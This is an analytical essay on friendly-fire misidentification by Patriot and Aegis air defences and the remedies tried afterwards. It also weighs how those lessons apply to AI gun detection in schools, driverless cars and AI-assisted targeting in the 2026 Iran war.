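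Under that reading, an operator does not have to do in ten seconds something that people do badly. It also relies much more on what the commander knows beforehand. A commander who approves an automatic mode has to predict which aircraft will be in the area and how the software will classify them, and the Army's planners got both wrong in 2003.

The directive requires senior officials to give most autonomous weapons an additional review, but supervised systems that defend occupied bases, ships and vehicles against fast or massed attacks can be exempt. Patriot's automatic mode was built for much the same purpose, so the exemption covers the kind of weapon with the best-documented record of killing friendly aircrew by mistake. Reviewers can do little about the speed of an incoming missile, but they could still examine how these systems operate during the hours when there is no attack.

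An operator-supervised weapon also has to let someone end an engagement. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) listed this ability among the things the directive's procedures ensure. Patriot had it in 2003, but the crew that shot down the Tornado saw no reason to use it.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) notes that some weapons can technically operate autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because policy requires a person to take part. Patriot was one of these weapons until its crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War.

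On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the first fixed schedule for revising it. Gallego feared that a hasty update could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement. As the deadline approached, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* argued that the Pentagon should build human control into the weapons instead of relying on better definitions. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

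Separately, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 already contains a section on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 would go further and put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

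The Pentagon is preparing to use many more such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and robotic weapons is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo describes the command's mission as building unmanned systems quickly and at low cost, and "winning the cost exchange". Large numbers of cheap weapons would leave each operator with more to supervise and less time for each.

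The phrases "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" do not specify how many seconds an operator must have, what independent evidence must be available, or how often a crew must catch the machine's errors in testing. Some flexibility is useful, because a ship under missile attack and a drone following a car for eight hours need different rules. But responsibility can be assigned after the missile has hit, and an army could comply with either phrase while giving its crews no more time or information than the crew that shot down the Tornado had.

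## Which remedies have reduced misidentification, and at what cost?

The US armed forces changed displays, training, rules and software after the *Vincennes*, Patriot and *Gettysburg* shootdowns, but friendly fire continues and probably destroyed four American jets in 2026. TWZ relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter, not a ground battery, shot down the three F-15Es lost in March. *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the F-16 lost on 4 December and the US fighter believed to have shot it down were both defending ships and American forces.

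These losses are weak evidence against the earlier reforms, most of which concerned ships and missile batteries rather than fighters. Shootdowns are also too rare to show whether a reform worked. If a force shoots down an average of four friendly aircraft per decade, it has about a 24 percent chance of shooting down two or fewer in the next decade even if nothing changes. A reform introduced between the two decades would then seem to have at least halved the problem. Evidence of an effect therefore has to come mainly from simulators, operational tests and equipment records.

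### Displays and team training after the *Vincennes*

The US Navy responded to the *Vincennes* shootdown with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). In early simulator tests, experienced officers made several of the errors proposed to explain why the crew thought Flight 655 was descending. They confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending or the reverse, and kept their first assessment of a threat after new information had arrived. A mistaken track number or a fixed expectation could therefore plausibly have misled the *Vincennes* crew, but the tests cannot show which did.

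*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a display intended to prevent such errors without making the decision for the officers. The display used data the ship already had. One panel plotted an aircraft's current and past altitude against its distance from the ship, so that an officer could see a climb instead of having to remember a series of numbers. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it.

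Eight expert teams, each including a ship's captain and a tactical action officer, worked through four simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous tracks and little time. Each team had the new display in two missions and only its usual equipment in the other two. The researchers varied the order and asked the officers at set times which tracks mattered most. They then compared the answers with those of five independent experts.

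| Measure | Result with the new display |
|---|---|
| Critical tracks identified, early and midway | Significantly more |
| Critical tracks identified, late | No clear difference |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings sent and tracks illuminated with radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Share of talk that concerned critical tracks | No significant difference |

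The display probably helped officers follow what was happening, since they recognised important tracks sooner and asked for basic information less often. But none of these measures counts attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. Teams that take more defensive action miss fewer threats, but a team could achieve that simply by lowering its threshold for calling a track hostile, which would also lead it to misidentify more friendly and neutral aircraft. After the test, the officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding wrongful attacks, but that was only their opinion, and they looked more often at the panels that gave quick summaries.

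The experiment also could not separate the effects of the individual panels. One panel showed how closely a track matched a template for known threats. The officers neither liked it nor used it as intended, and the designers dropped it after the experiment.

TADMUS also produced training in decision making and teamwork. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, report that earlier experiments had found improvements from the training and the display separately. The full training would have taken about twelve and a half hours, so they chose five and a half hours of it for a final experiment. In one exercise, a team replayed a scenario and paused it when an inbound aircraft came within range to attack but was still inside its own country's airspace, where the rules did not yet allow a warning.

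The plan compared eight teams that had both the training and the display with eight that had neither. Five other teams had already used the display alone. No group had the training alone, so the design was better suited to testing whether the combination worked than to measuring how much the training added. The 1999 paper describes the plan but not the results.

### Taking away the authority to fire

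In 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission. This is the surest way to prevent a wrongful shot, because a crew that obeys the rule cannot fire because of its own mistake alone. According to Hawley, the Air Force still held authority over Patriot firing in 2017.

He considers the rule often impractical against ballistic missiles. By the MIT presentation's timings, a Patriot crew facing one of Iraq's shorter-range missiles would have had only 80 to 190 seconds, after completing its own steps, to ask for permission, get an answer and fly the interceptor to its target. If the radio link failed, the rule would prevent the crew from firing at all. Nobody learned how much the rule would have weakened missile defense in 2003, because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

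A milder restriction, the order to keep launchers on standby, had already contributed to Lieutenant White's death. A new safeguard changes how the rest of the system works, so an army needs to test the safeguard with the rest of the system before crews rely on it.

The Army later tried to move the decision to people with more information. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the Army believed two people in a van could no longer handle engagements by themselves. It added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post, modelled on the operations room of an Aegis cruiser. The centre had to give a more accurate picture quickly enough to be useful. The Army tried it out in the same operational test in which simulated fratricides remained frequent, but poor training had compromised that test, so the result is weak evidence about the centre itself. The Aegis model also gives reason for caution, because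 the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* both had such a room, and the larger teams in them passed errors from one person to the next.

### Safe-return corridors

A safe-return corridor is a route that planners reserve for friendly aircraft coming back from a mission. Missile crews know to expect friendly aircraft there, even if a transponder fails. The Defense Science Board recommended corridors after the 2003 shootdowns to add protection beyond repairing the IFF system.

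A hypothetical example shows how a corridor helps and whom it puts at risk. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones approach a base. Without a corridor, about 1 percent of the aircraft in any part of the sky a crew watches are hostile. Now suppose 950 of the friendly aircraft and 2 of the hostile ones fly along a corridor.

| Where the aircraft is | Friendly | Hostile | Share hostile |
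|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the corridor | 950 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Outside it | 50 | 8 | 14% |

The 950 aircraft that stay on course become safer, but the crew has good reason to suspect the 50 that stray. Some of those 50 will be damaged, and the damage that pushed them off course may also have broken their transponders. Captain Rogers treated Flight 655's distance from the centre of its air route as a reason to suspect it, although the airliner was only a few miles off the centre and well inside the route's limits.

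The Board's public summary gives no estimate of how many aircraft a corridor would save. The best indirect evidence comes from the tests of the early 1990s, where the rate of simulated fratricide was high when missiles and fighters shared airspace. Those tests suggest that separating them matters, but they did not measure what happens when an enemy finds the corridor or a tired pilot misses it.

### New equipment and repairs

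Forces have often been slow to buy better identification technology after a failure. *Air-to-Ground Fratricide Reduction Technology* (Larkin, 2005) examined aircraft that attack ground targets. After friendly fire killed many Americans in the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon studied devices for identifying vehicles from the air but had fielded no major one by 2003. On 23 March 2003, two A-10 aircraft attacked a company of US Marines near Nasiriyah for 15 minutes. Up to ten Marines died in the attacks, though investigators could not separate the effects of friendly and enemy fire. One of the company's lieutenants said that an A-10 had also strafed him in the 1991 war.

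In 2003, coalition ground forces had electronic maps of friendly positions, but they used up to nine systems. Many vehicles carried none of them, and the network was too slow to show moving vehicles accurately. A pilot using such a map can wrongly assume that an empty spot on it has no friendly forces.

Larkin concludes that rules and procedures alone cannot bring fratricide below its current level. His evidence shows that they had not done so in three wars, but because the technology hardly changed between those wars, we can't tell from it how much new technology would have helped. He also notes that the radio tags then being tested would still have divided targets only into "friendly" and "unknown".

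For air defence, the Defense Science Board wanted a shared air picture as well as working IFF. It found that American systems were "a long way from" routinely exchanging and matching their tracks, although people tended to assume they already did, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Pentagon planned to gradually replace Patriot by about 2015 with a better-connected system whose three radars would cover every direction. The Board thought this would be difficult and expected the military to need Patriot well into the future. In 2017, Hawley was still describing the shortcomings of Patriot units.

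The *Gettysburg* had much of what the Board had asked for, including a newer IFF mode, a data link and pooled radar data, but its crew still fired on two friendly jets. Even with newer equipment, the crew needed to know whether it was working. In December 2025, Navy officers told TWZ and other reporters that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident and had begun 15 training initiatives. One officer said the Navy was still correcting the IFF fault across the fleet.

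These figures describe effort rather than results, but the Navy could measure the effect of the software work fairly easily. The *Gettysburg* had averaged eleven logged Mode 5 failures a day. If failures occur at random at that rate, only about one day in 60,000 would pass without any, so even one such day after an update would be strong evidence of improvement. The effect of the training is harder to judge. The cruiser's crew had practiced little with the carrier's group, and a better course ashore cannot replace time spent working together.

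### Training for surprises

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". The phrase is from the board's classified report, which Hawley excerpted in 2007.

Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army's Patriot training now included incidents like those of 2003, and that instructors taught crews how to question the system's classification of a track. He thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. But training had not become much longer, and soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still happened in operational tests, particularly when events did not go as expected.

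This is discouraging, but it does not show that training on surprises fails, because the Army had not really tried it. A crew that rehearses the Tornado incident learns to recognise that incident. The rehearsal may become another drill, and the next false track will probably look different. Earlier training had the same fault. Before the 2006 test, Hawley's team saw crews complete every scheduled event without reaching the intended standard of performance. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. Even so, the request to release the software for use included little about the problem.

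Training on surprises may also make crews too cautious. To give them enough practice, instructors have to make false tracks far more common than they are in war, and a crew that has seen a false missile in every second exercise may hesitate over a real one. Examiners would therefore have to score missed threats as well as false hostiles, and use scenarios the crew had never seen. Otherwise they could mistake a more cautious crew for a more accurate one.

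### Showing what the computer does not know

A crew is more likely to doubt a label if the display shows how much evidence supports it. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory have applied a method for this called the transferable belief model. Farrell explains how the model keeps ignorance separate from probability in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022).

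Suppose a track could be friendly, neutral or hostile, and the crew has no evidence about which it is. A computer that must assign probabilities might give each possibility 33 percent. It would show the same figures if the three had been equally common in years of records. The belief model instead assigns all its belief, or "mass", to the set of three, without dividing it among them.

Suppose the track does not answer an IFF query. Because the equipment is unreliable, the computer puts a mass of only 0.6 on "neutral or hostile" and leaves 0.4 on the whole set. The track's speed suggests a military aircraft, so the computer puts 0.5 on "friendly or hostile" and leaves the other 0.5 on the whole set. To combine the two clues, it multiplies each mass from the first by each mass from the second and gives each product to the possibilities that both sets share.

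| Calculation | What the evidence supports | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 × 0.5 | Hostile | 0.30 |
| 0.6 × 0.5 | Neutral or hostile | 0.30 |
| 0.4 × 0.5 | Friendly or hostile | 0.20 |
| 0.4 × 0.5 | Any of the three | 0.20 |

Only 0.30 of the mass is assigned specifically to "hostile". When a decision is needed, the method turns masses into probabilities by dividing each mass equally among the possibilities in its set. That gives about 62 percent for hostile, 22 percent for neutral and 17 percent for friendly. A display limited to "friend" or "foe" would show "foe". The operator would not learn that most of the mass was still not assigned to any single possibility, or that a second IFF query from another ship might settle the question.

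One weakness of equal sharing is that it introduces a base rate nobody chose. In the example, all of the mass is compatible with a hostile aircraft and 0.40 of it with a friendly one, so the evidence favours "hostile" by only 2.5 to 1. If one track in 1,000 is hostile and the rest are friendly, the chance that the aircraft is hostile is about 0.25 percent, not the 62 percent that equal sharing gives. The method can include a known base rate as another piece of evidence, but someone has to enter it.

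The model can also signal that the right answer may not be on the list. Farrell illustrates this with a patient who sees two doctors. One is 99 percent sure of migraine, the other is 99 percent sure of allergies, and each gives a 1 percent chance of a stroke. Standard ways of combining their opinions give a 100 percent chance of a stroke, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor ruled out. The belief model assigns 0.01 percent to stroke and 99.99 percent to "none of these". An identification system whose only categories are military vehicles could use the same signal for an ambulance.

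The example is a little unfair to the standard methods, because the absurd answer depends on each doctor giving the other's diagnosis no chance. If each had given it 1 percent, the combined chance of a stroke would be about half a percent. The belief model's warning can also disappear when masses are turned into probabilities, because the formula leaves out the "none of these" share and scales up the rest, which makes stroke 100 percent again. The crew would benefit only if the display showed the conflict beside the probabilities.

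The method may be most useful when tracks cross. Suppose the computer rates one track 90 percent likely to be hostile and another 90 percent likely to be civilian, and the two then pass so close together that the radar can no longer tell which is which. Farrell writes that existing systems either label both "unknown", which discards what the crew knew, or leave the labels alone, which gives each an even chance of being on the wrong aircraft. The belief model puts 0.82 of each track's mass on "hostile or civilian" and 0.09 on each possibility alone. If a camera later identifies one as civilian, the computer can infer that the other is the hostile one.

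These calculations show that a computer can track doubt consistently, but not that a crew with a minute to decide would read the result correctly or shoot fewer friendly forces. In the Canadian experiments, people relied on an aid more appropriately when a graphic showed its reliability. That gives some reason for hope, but the graphics were much simpler than a list of overlapping sets. Farrell proposes reporting a broader category, such as "fighter" instead of a particular type, when the evidence cannot support a precise one, which would be easier to read than such a list.

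### Measured effects and plausible ones

| Remedy | Evidence that it works | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| TADMUS display | Better awareness and quicker defence in a simulator | Effect on wrongful attacks unmeasured |
| Withdrawing authority to fire | Prevents unapproved shots if crews obey | Missiles may land before permission arrives |
| Safe-return corridors | Indirect, from tests without separation | More suspicion of friends who stray |
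| *Gettysburg* software repairs | Spending announced, but no failure rates | Over $55 million |
| Training on surprises | Only partly tried; errors continued | Crew time; possible hesitation over real threats |
| Belief functions | Worked calculations | More to read under time pressure |

The clearest measured reductions in friends shot come from the rifle and checkpoint experiments, in which people had an aid that correctly recognised friends. Those results make reliable IFF the best-supported remedy, although the Navy has published no results from its repairs. A visible fault warning would be a sensible addition, so that when the aid is broken, crews do not take the lack of a friendly signal as a sign of an enemy.

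## Do these lessons hold for AI perception outside air defence?

Patriot and Aegis applied engineer-written rules to radar tracks, which hold little more than an object's position, height and speed. Most software that now identifies people and objects learned from examples and works on far more detailed images, so a developer could reasonably object that the old failures are a poor guide to the new systems. Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile because its criteria were loose enough to fit a descending jet. A model trained on thousands of recorded landings might well have told the jet from a missile.

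The objection holds for that fault but not for most of the others. With any classifier, the crew that shot down the Tornado would still have had no direct link to headquarters, and the order to make launchers ready would still have caused the launch of the missile that killed Lieutenant White. Bayes' rule applies equally whether labels come from written rules or learned weights.

Patriot's loose criteria covered missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have, and engineers who select training images face the same kind of choice. The Brookings article on military AI also connects Patriot to training data, though this is only an analogy, because Patriot's criteria were not learned from data. The article cites Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 naval study of Patriot and argues that particular errors are hard to foresee but their bad outcomes fall into similar categories.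 A planner can therefore prepare for a friendly aircraft being labelled hostile without knowing what will cause the mistake.

Learned systems are harder to correct in one respect. The RAF's investigators could name the criteria they wanted changed, but a learned classifier has millions of weights instead of a list of criteria, and retraining it to fix one fault can create another. When Wang and colleagues trained a detector to resist patterned car roofs, for example, it became worse at handling blurred images.

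These lessons hold better in settings that share more of four features with air defence: an opponent, a low base rate of real threats, only seconds to decide, and poor feedback about errors. Air defence crews get poor feedback because shootdowns are rare and much of what inquiries find stays secret.

### A snack bag in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police drew their guns on Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating Doritos. Omnilert's software, which searches security-camera footage for firearms, had flagged him as possibly holding a gun. The timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

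| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's director of school safety, a safety manager and a county police official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

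*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the images before forwarding them. They therefore let the error through, and the district's reviewers caught it within two minutes. Police still came because the principal had missed the cancellation.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. A user doing this on a phone could miss the cancellation, which came as a separate text. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds. Under the district's procedure, principals received alerts for information only, and the safety staff decided whether to call the police.

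Allen and three friends sued in November 2026. According to Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, they allege in their complaint that eight officers came and handcuffed all four boys, and that the officers had not seen the cancellation either.

The correct answer existed for 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, so time pressure does not explain this failure. The alarm reached more people than its cancellation did, and it became more certain as people passed it on. A possible gun in a camera image reached the first officer as a report of a person with a weapon, much as a doubtful IFF reply on the *Vincennes* became an "F-14" on the room's large screens. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. A simpler safeguard would be to put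 the word "cancelled" across the picture itself.

The inspector general also found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not just to the bag. The company said that the lighting on the bag contributed. The inspector general saw no racial bias, on the grounds that the software does not consider race, but Allen's grandfather disagrees. A classifier that is never given a person's race can still make more errors with one group than another, for instance if a dark object is harder to make out in a dark hand. Settling the question would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups.

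### How rare a gun is

Omnilert's staff filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same period, out of 10,000 flagged objects, 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police. In their lawsuit, the students count the other 99 percent of alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that some of those alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the software's error rate is below 99 percent.

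According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent. Where guns are this rare, such a score is a poor guide to the true probability unless someone has adjusted it for the base rate.

The number of cameras makes the problem worse. If the software classified one image per second from each of the district's 7,000 cameras, it would make about 600 million classifications a day. An error rate of one in 100 million would still produce about six false alarms daily.

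Baltimore City, a separate school district, uses scanners at school entrances. In a pilot, they processed about 14,000 entries each morning and raised an alert for about 30 percent, according to the radio station WCBM. Those roughly 4,200 alerts a morning were mostly for items such as laptops and glasses cases. The scanners found no guns in one school year and one BB gun in part of the next. These false alarms are far more frequent than Omnilert's but do less harm, because staff can resolve them by looking in a bag. An alert that brings armed officers needs much stronger evidence.

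Schools quickly find out when an alarm is false. In November 2025, the software reported a possible gun at Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, but police found no threat, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes a school that had agreed to help train a different detector but switched it off because it kept flagging everyday items.

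Missed guns are harder to count, because they usually leave no record unless someone fires them. In January 2025 a student killed a 16-year-old girl at Antioch High School in Nashville, where an Omnilert system was installed, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. A survivor's lawsuit alleges that the system was working but did not detect the handgun before the first shots. It also alleges that Omnilert failed to disclose limitations, including those of camera placement, lighting and distance. No court has ruled on the claim.

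The software has had successes too. Carder (2026) reports in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* that one district's system identified six real firearms. Calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many guns the cameras could have seen.

### Driverless cars

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automatic mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

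The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", switched between the two several times, and then classified her as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was crossing the road. The *Gettysburg*'s crew may have lost a friendly identification in a similar way when the radar dropped a jet's track. Uber's designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings.

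The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It did not brake for the next second because Uber's engineers had added a delay to prevent hard braking at false alarms. The safety operator, whose job was to take over, had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

The car could have stopped for Herzberg without identifying her as a pedestrian. It was more than 100 metres away when it first detected her, travelling at about 43 miles an hour (19 metres a second), and hard braking on a dry road could have stopped it in less than 30 metres. Slowing down would have been right whether the object was a vehicle, a bicycle or a person. A missile crew has no response that is as safe for every possible target, because holding fire protects an airliner but may let an incoming missile through. Braking has a drawback even for a car if another driver is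 close behind, but it is minor compared with a death.

Driverless cars, like air defence systems, have little time to make decisions, but the two have little else in common. Few people try to disguise themselves from a car. Cars often encounter pedestrians, though rarely one pushing a bicycle across a dark road away from a crossing. Feedback is also much better, because the cars record what their sensors detected and engineers can study near misses as well as crashes.

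Better feedback may be one reason the later record is good. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo was assessing its own product, and the result reflects speed, caution and route as well as perception. But a reduction that large is hard to explain if the cars often fail to notice people. The mileage was too small to compare deaths, since American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles.

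### Target selection in the Iran war

US officials said the military relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven combines satellite images, radar and other data. Air Force Times reports that it also uses Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes, and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

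On that first day, 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Two US officials told The Intercept (2026) that military investigators had called the strike a "targeting error" in their preliminary findings.

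The best-documented cause is old data. Sources told CNN that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from intelligence that did not show the school. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected. CNN's sources also said that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

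Accounts conflict over AI's role in the Minab school strike. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. According to the article, the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas planners would have chosen the Revolutionary Guards complex at Minab in advance. In September, however, officials involved in the Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was among several preventable failures, according to Torpey. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The review was still unpublished in late October.

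These accounts are compatible. People may have left an outdated label in a database, Maven may have recommended the site because of that label, and other people may have accepted the recommendation without checking it. In that case, AI would have contributed to the failure but not started it. The reporting does not establish that image-recognition software classified a school as a military building.

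Other cases call for the same restraint. Just Security suggests that pattern-matching software may have prompted the 2021 Kabul strike, but concedes that it is impossible to know how the target was selected. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) used the loss of the three F-15Es to warn about AI before anyone knew the cause. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, were probably wrong to claim that operators had only seconds to check each target. In their view, its use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

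The time pressure at Minab came from the number of targets. The target was a building, which does not move, so nobody had to decide in seconds. Kahn and colleagues cite an Army unit in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people had worked on 1,000 targets for 24 hours without a break, each target would have received less than half an hour of one person's time. Central Command may well have used more people and prepared many targets before the war, but a faster system leaves less time for each check unless the staff grows with the number of targets.

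The base rate also differs here, because most entries on a military target list really are military. Checkers therefore have to find rare mistakes. If ten of 1,000 entries were wrong and checkers did as badly as the people in Wolfe's search experiment, they would miss three.

The public received little feedback about the strike, though the military's feedback may have been better. Torpey says some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. More than 120 days after the strike, the government had still not released its findings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Just Security proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose whenever a targeting algorithm contributed to civilian harm, even if it only gave advice.

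### Which lesson fits which setting

| | School gun detection | Driverless cars | Fixed military targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Sometimes, by hiding the gun | Rarely | Yes |
| Low base rate | Yes | Only for unusual cases | Wrong entries are rare, real targets are not |
| Seconds to decide | Not for reviewers, but for armed officers | Yes | No, though volume cuts the time per target |
| Poor feedback | Mainly about missed guns | No | Yes, at least in public |
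| Lesson from air defence | Expect false alarms, and send the cancellation wherever the alarm went | Do not rely on a distracted person to take over | Check the label against recent, independent evidence |

### Do machines make fewer errors than people?

One argument for learned systems is that they can be tested on many more examples than a human crew can. In a few hours, a computer can work through the 30,000 or so recorded examples needed to confirm a very low false-hostile rate. A human crew that spent one hour on each would need about 15 years of full-time work. Software also doesn't tire the way the people watching Mackworth's dial did.

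Engineers can also correct every copy of the software at once, while an army has to retrain its crews one by one. But while two tired guards may overlook different things, the same software on 7,000 cameras will tend to make the same mistake wherever the same hand position appears. Testing on millions of cases helps only if they resemble those that arise in use, and an opponent has a reason to create cases unlike the tested ones.

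Direct comparisons with people are scarce, and their results differ. The machine does better in Waymo's figures. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, human analysts identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time and less than 30 percent in bad conditions. Overall, Maven made about two and a half times as many errors as the analysts. The figures predate the version used in Iran, and a single accuracy score doesn't show how many of the errors would have endangered civilians.

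Software could also help with mistakes like the one at Minab. A person can't reread every old note about 1,000 sites in a day, but a program could compare each entry with recent satellite images and list those that no longer match. To do that, it would need access to the note that went unseen because the military's systems weren't connected.

An uncrewed system can also take the risk of waiting, an advantage that does not depend on its accuracy. Patriot crews fired in 2003 partly because they thought a missile was about to kill them. In the Brookings article, Lewis calls such waiting "tactical patience" and suggests letting an uncrewed system move closer to find out whether a threat is real, even if the enemy then destroys it. This would suit a drone following a car, but not a battery defending a crowded base, where waiting would endanger the people below.
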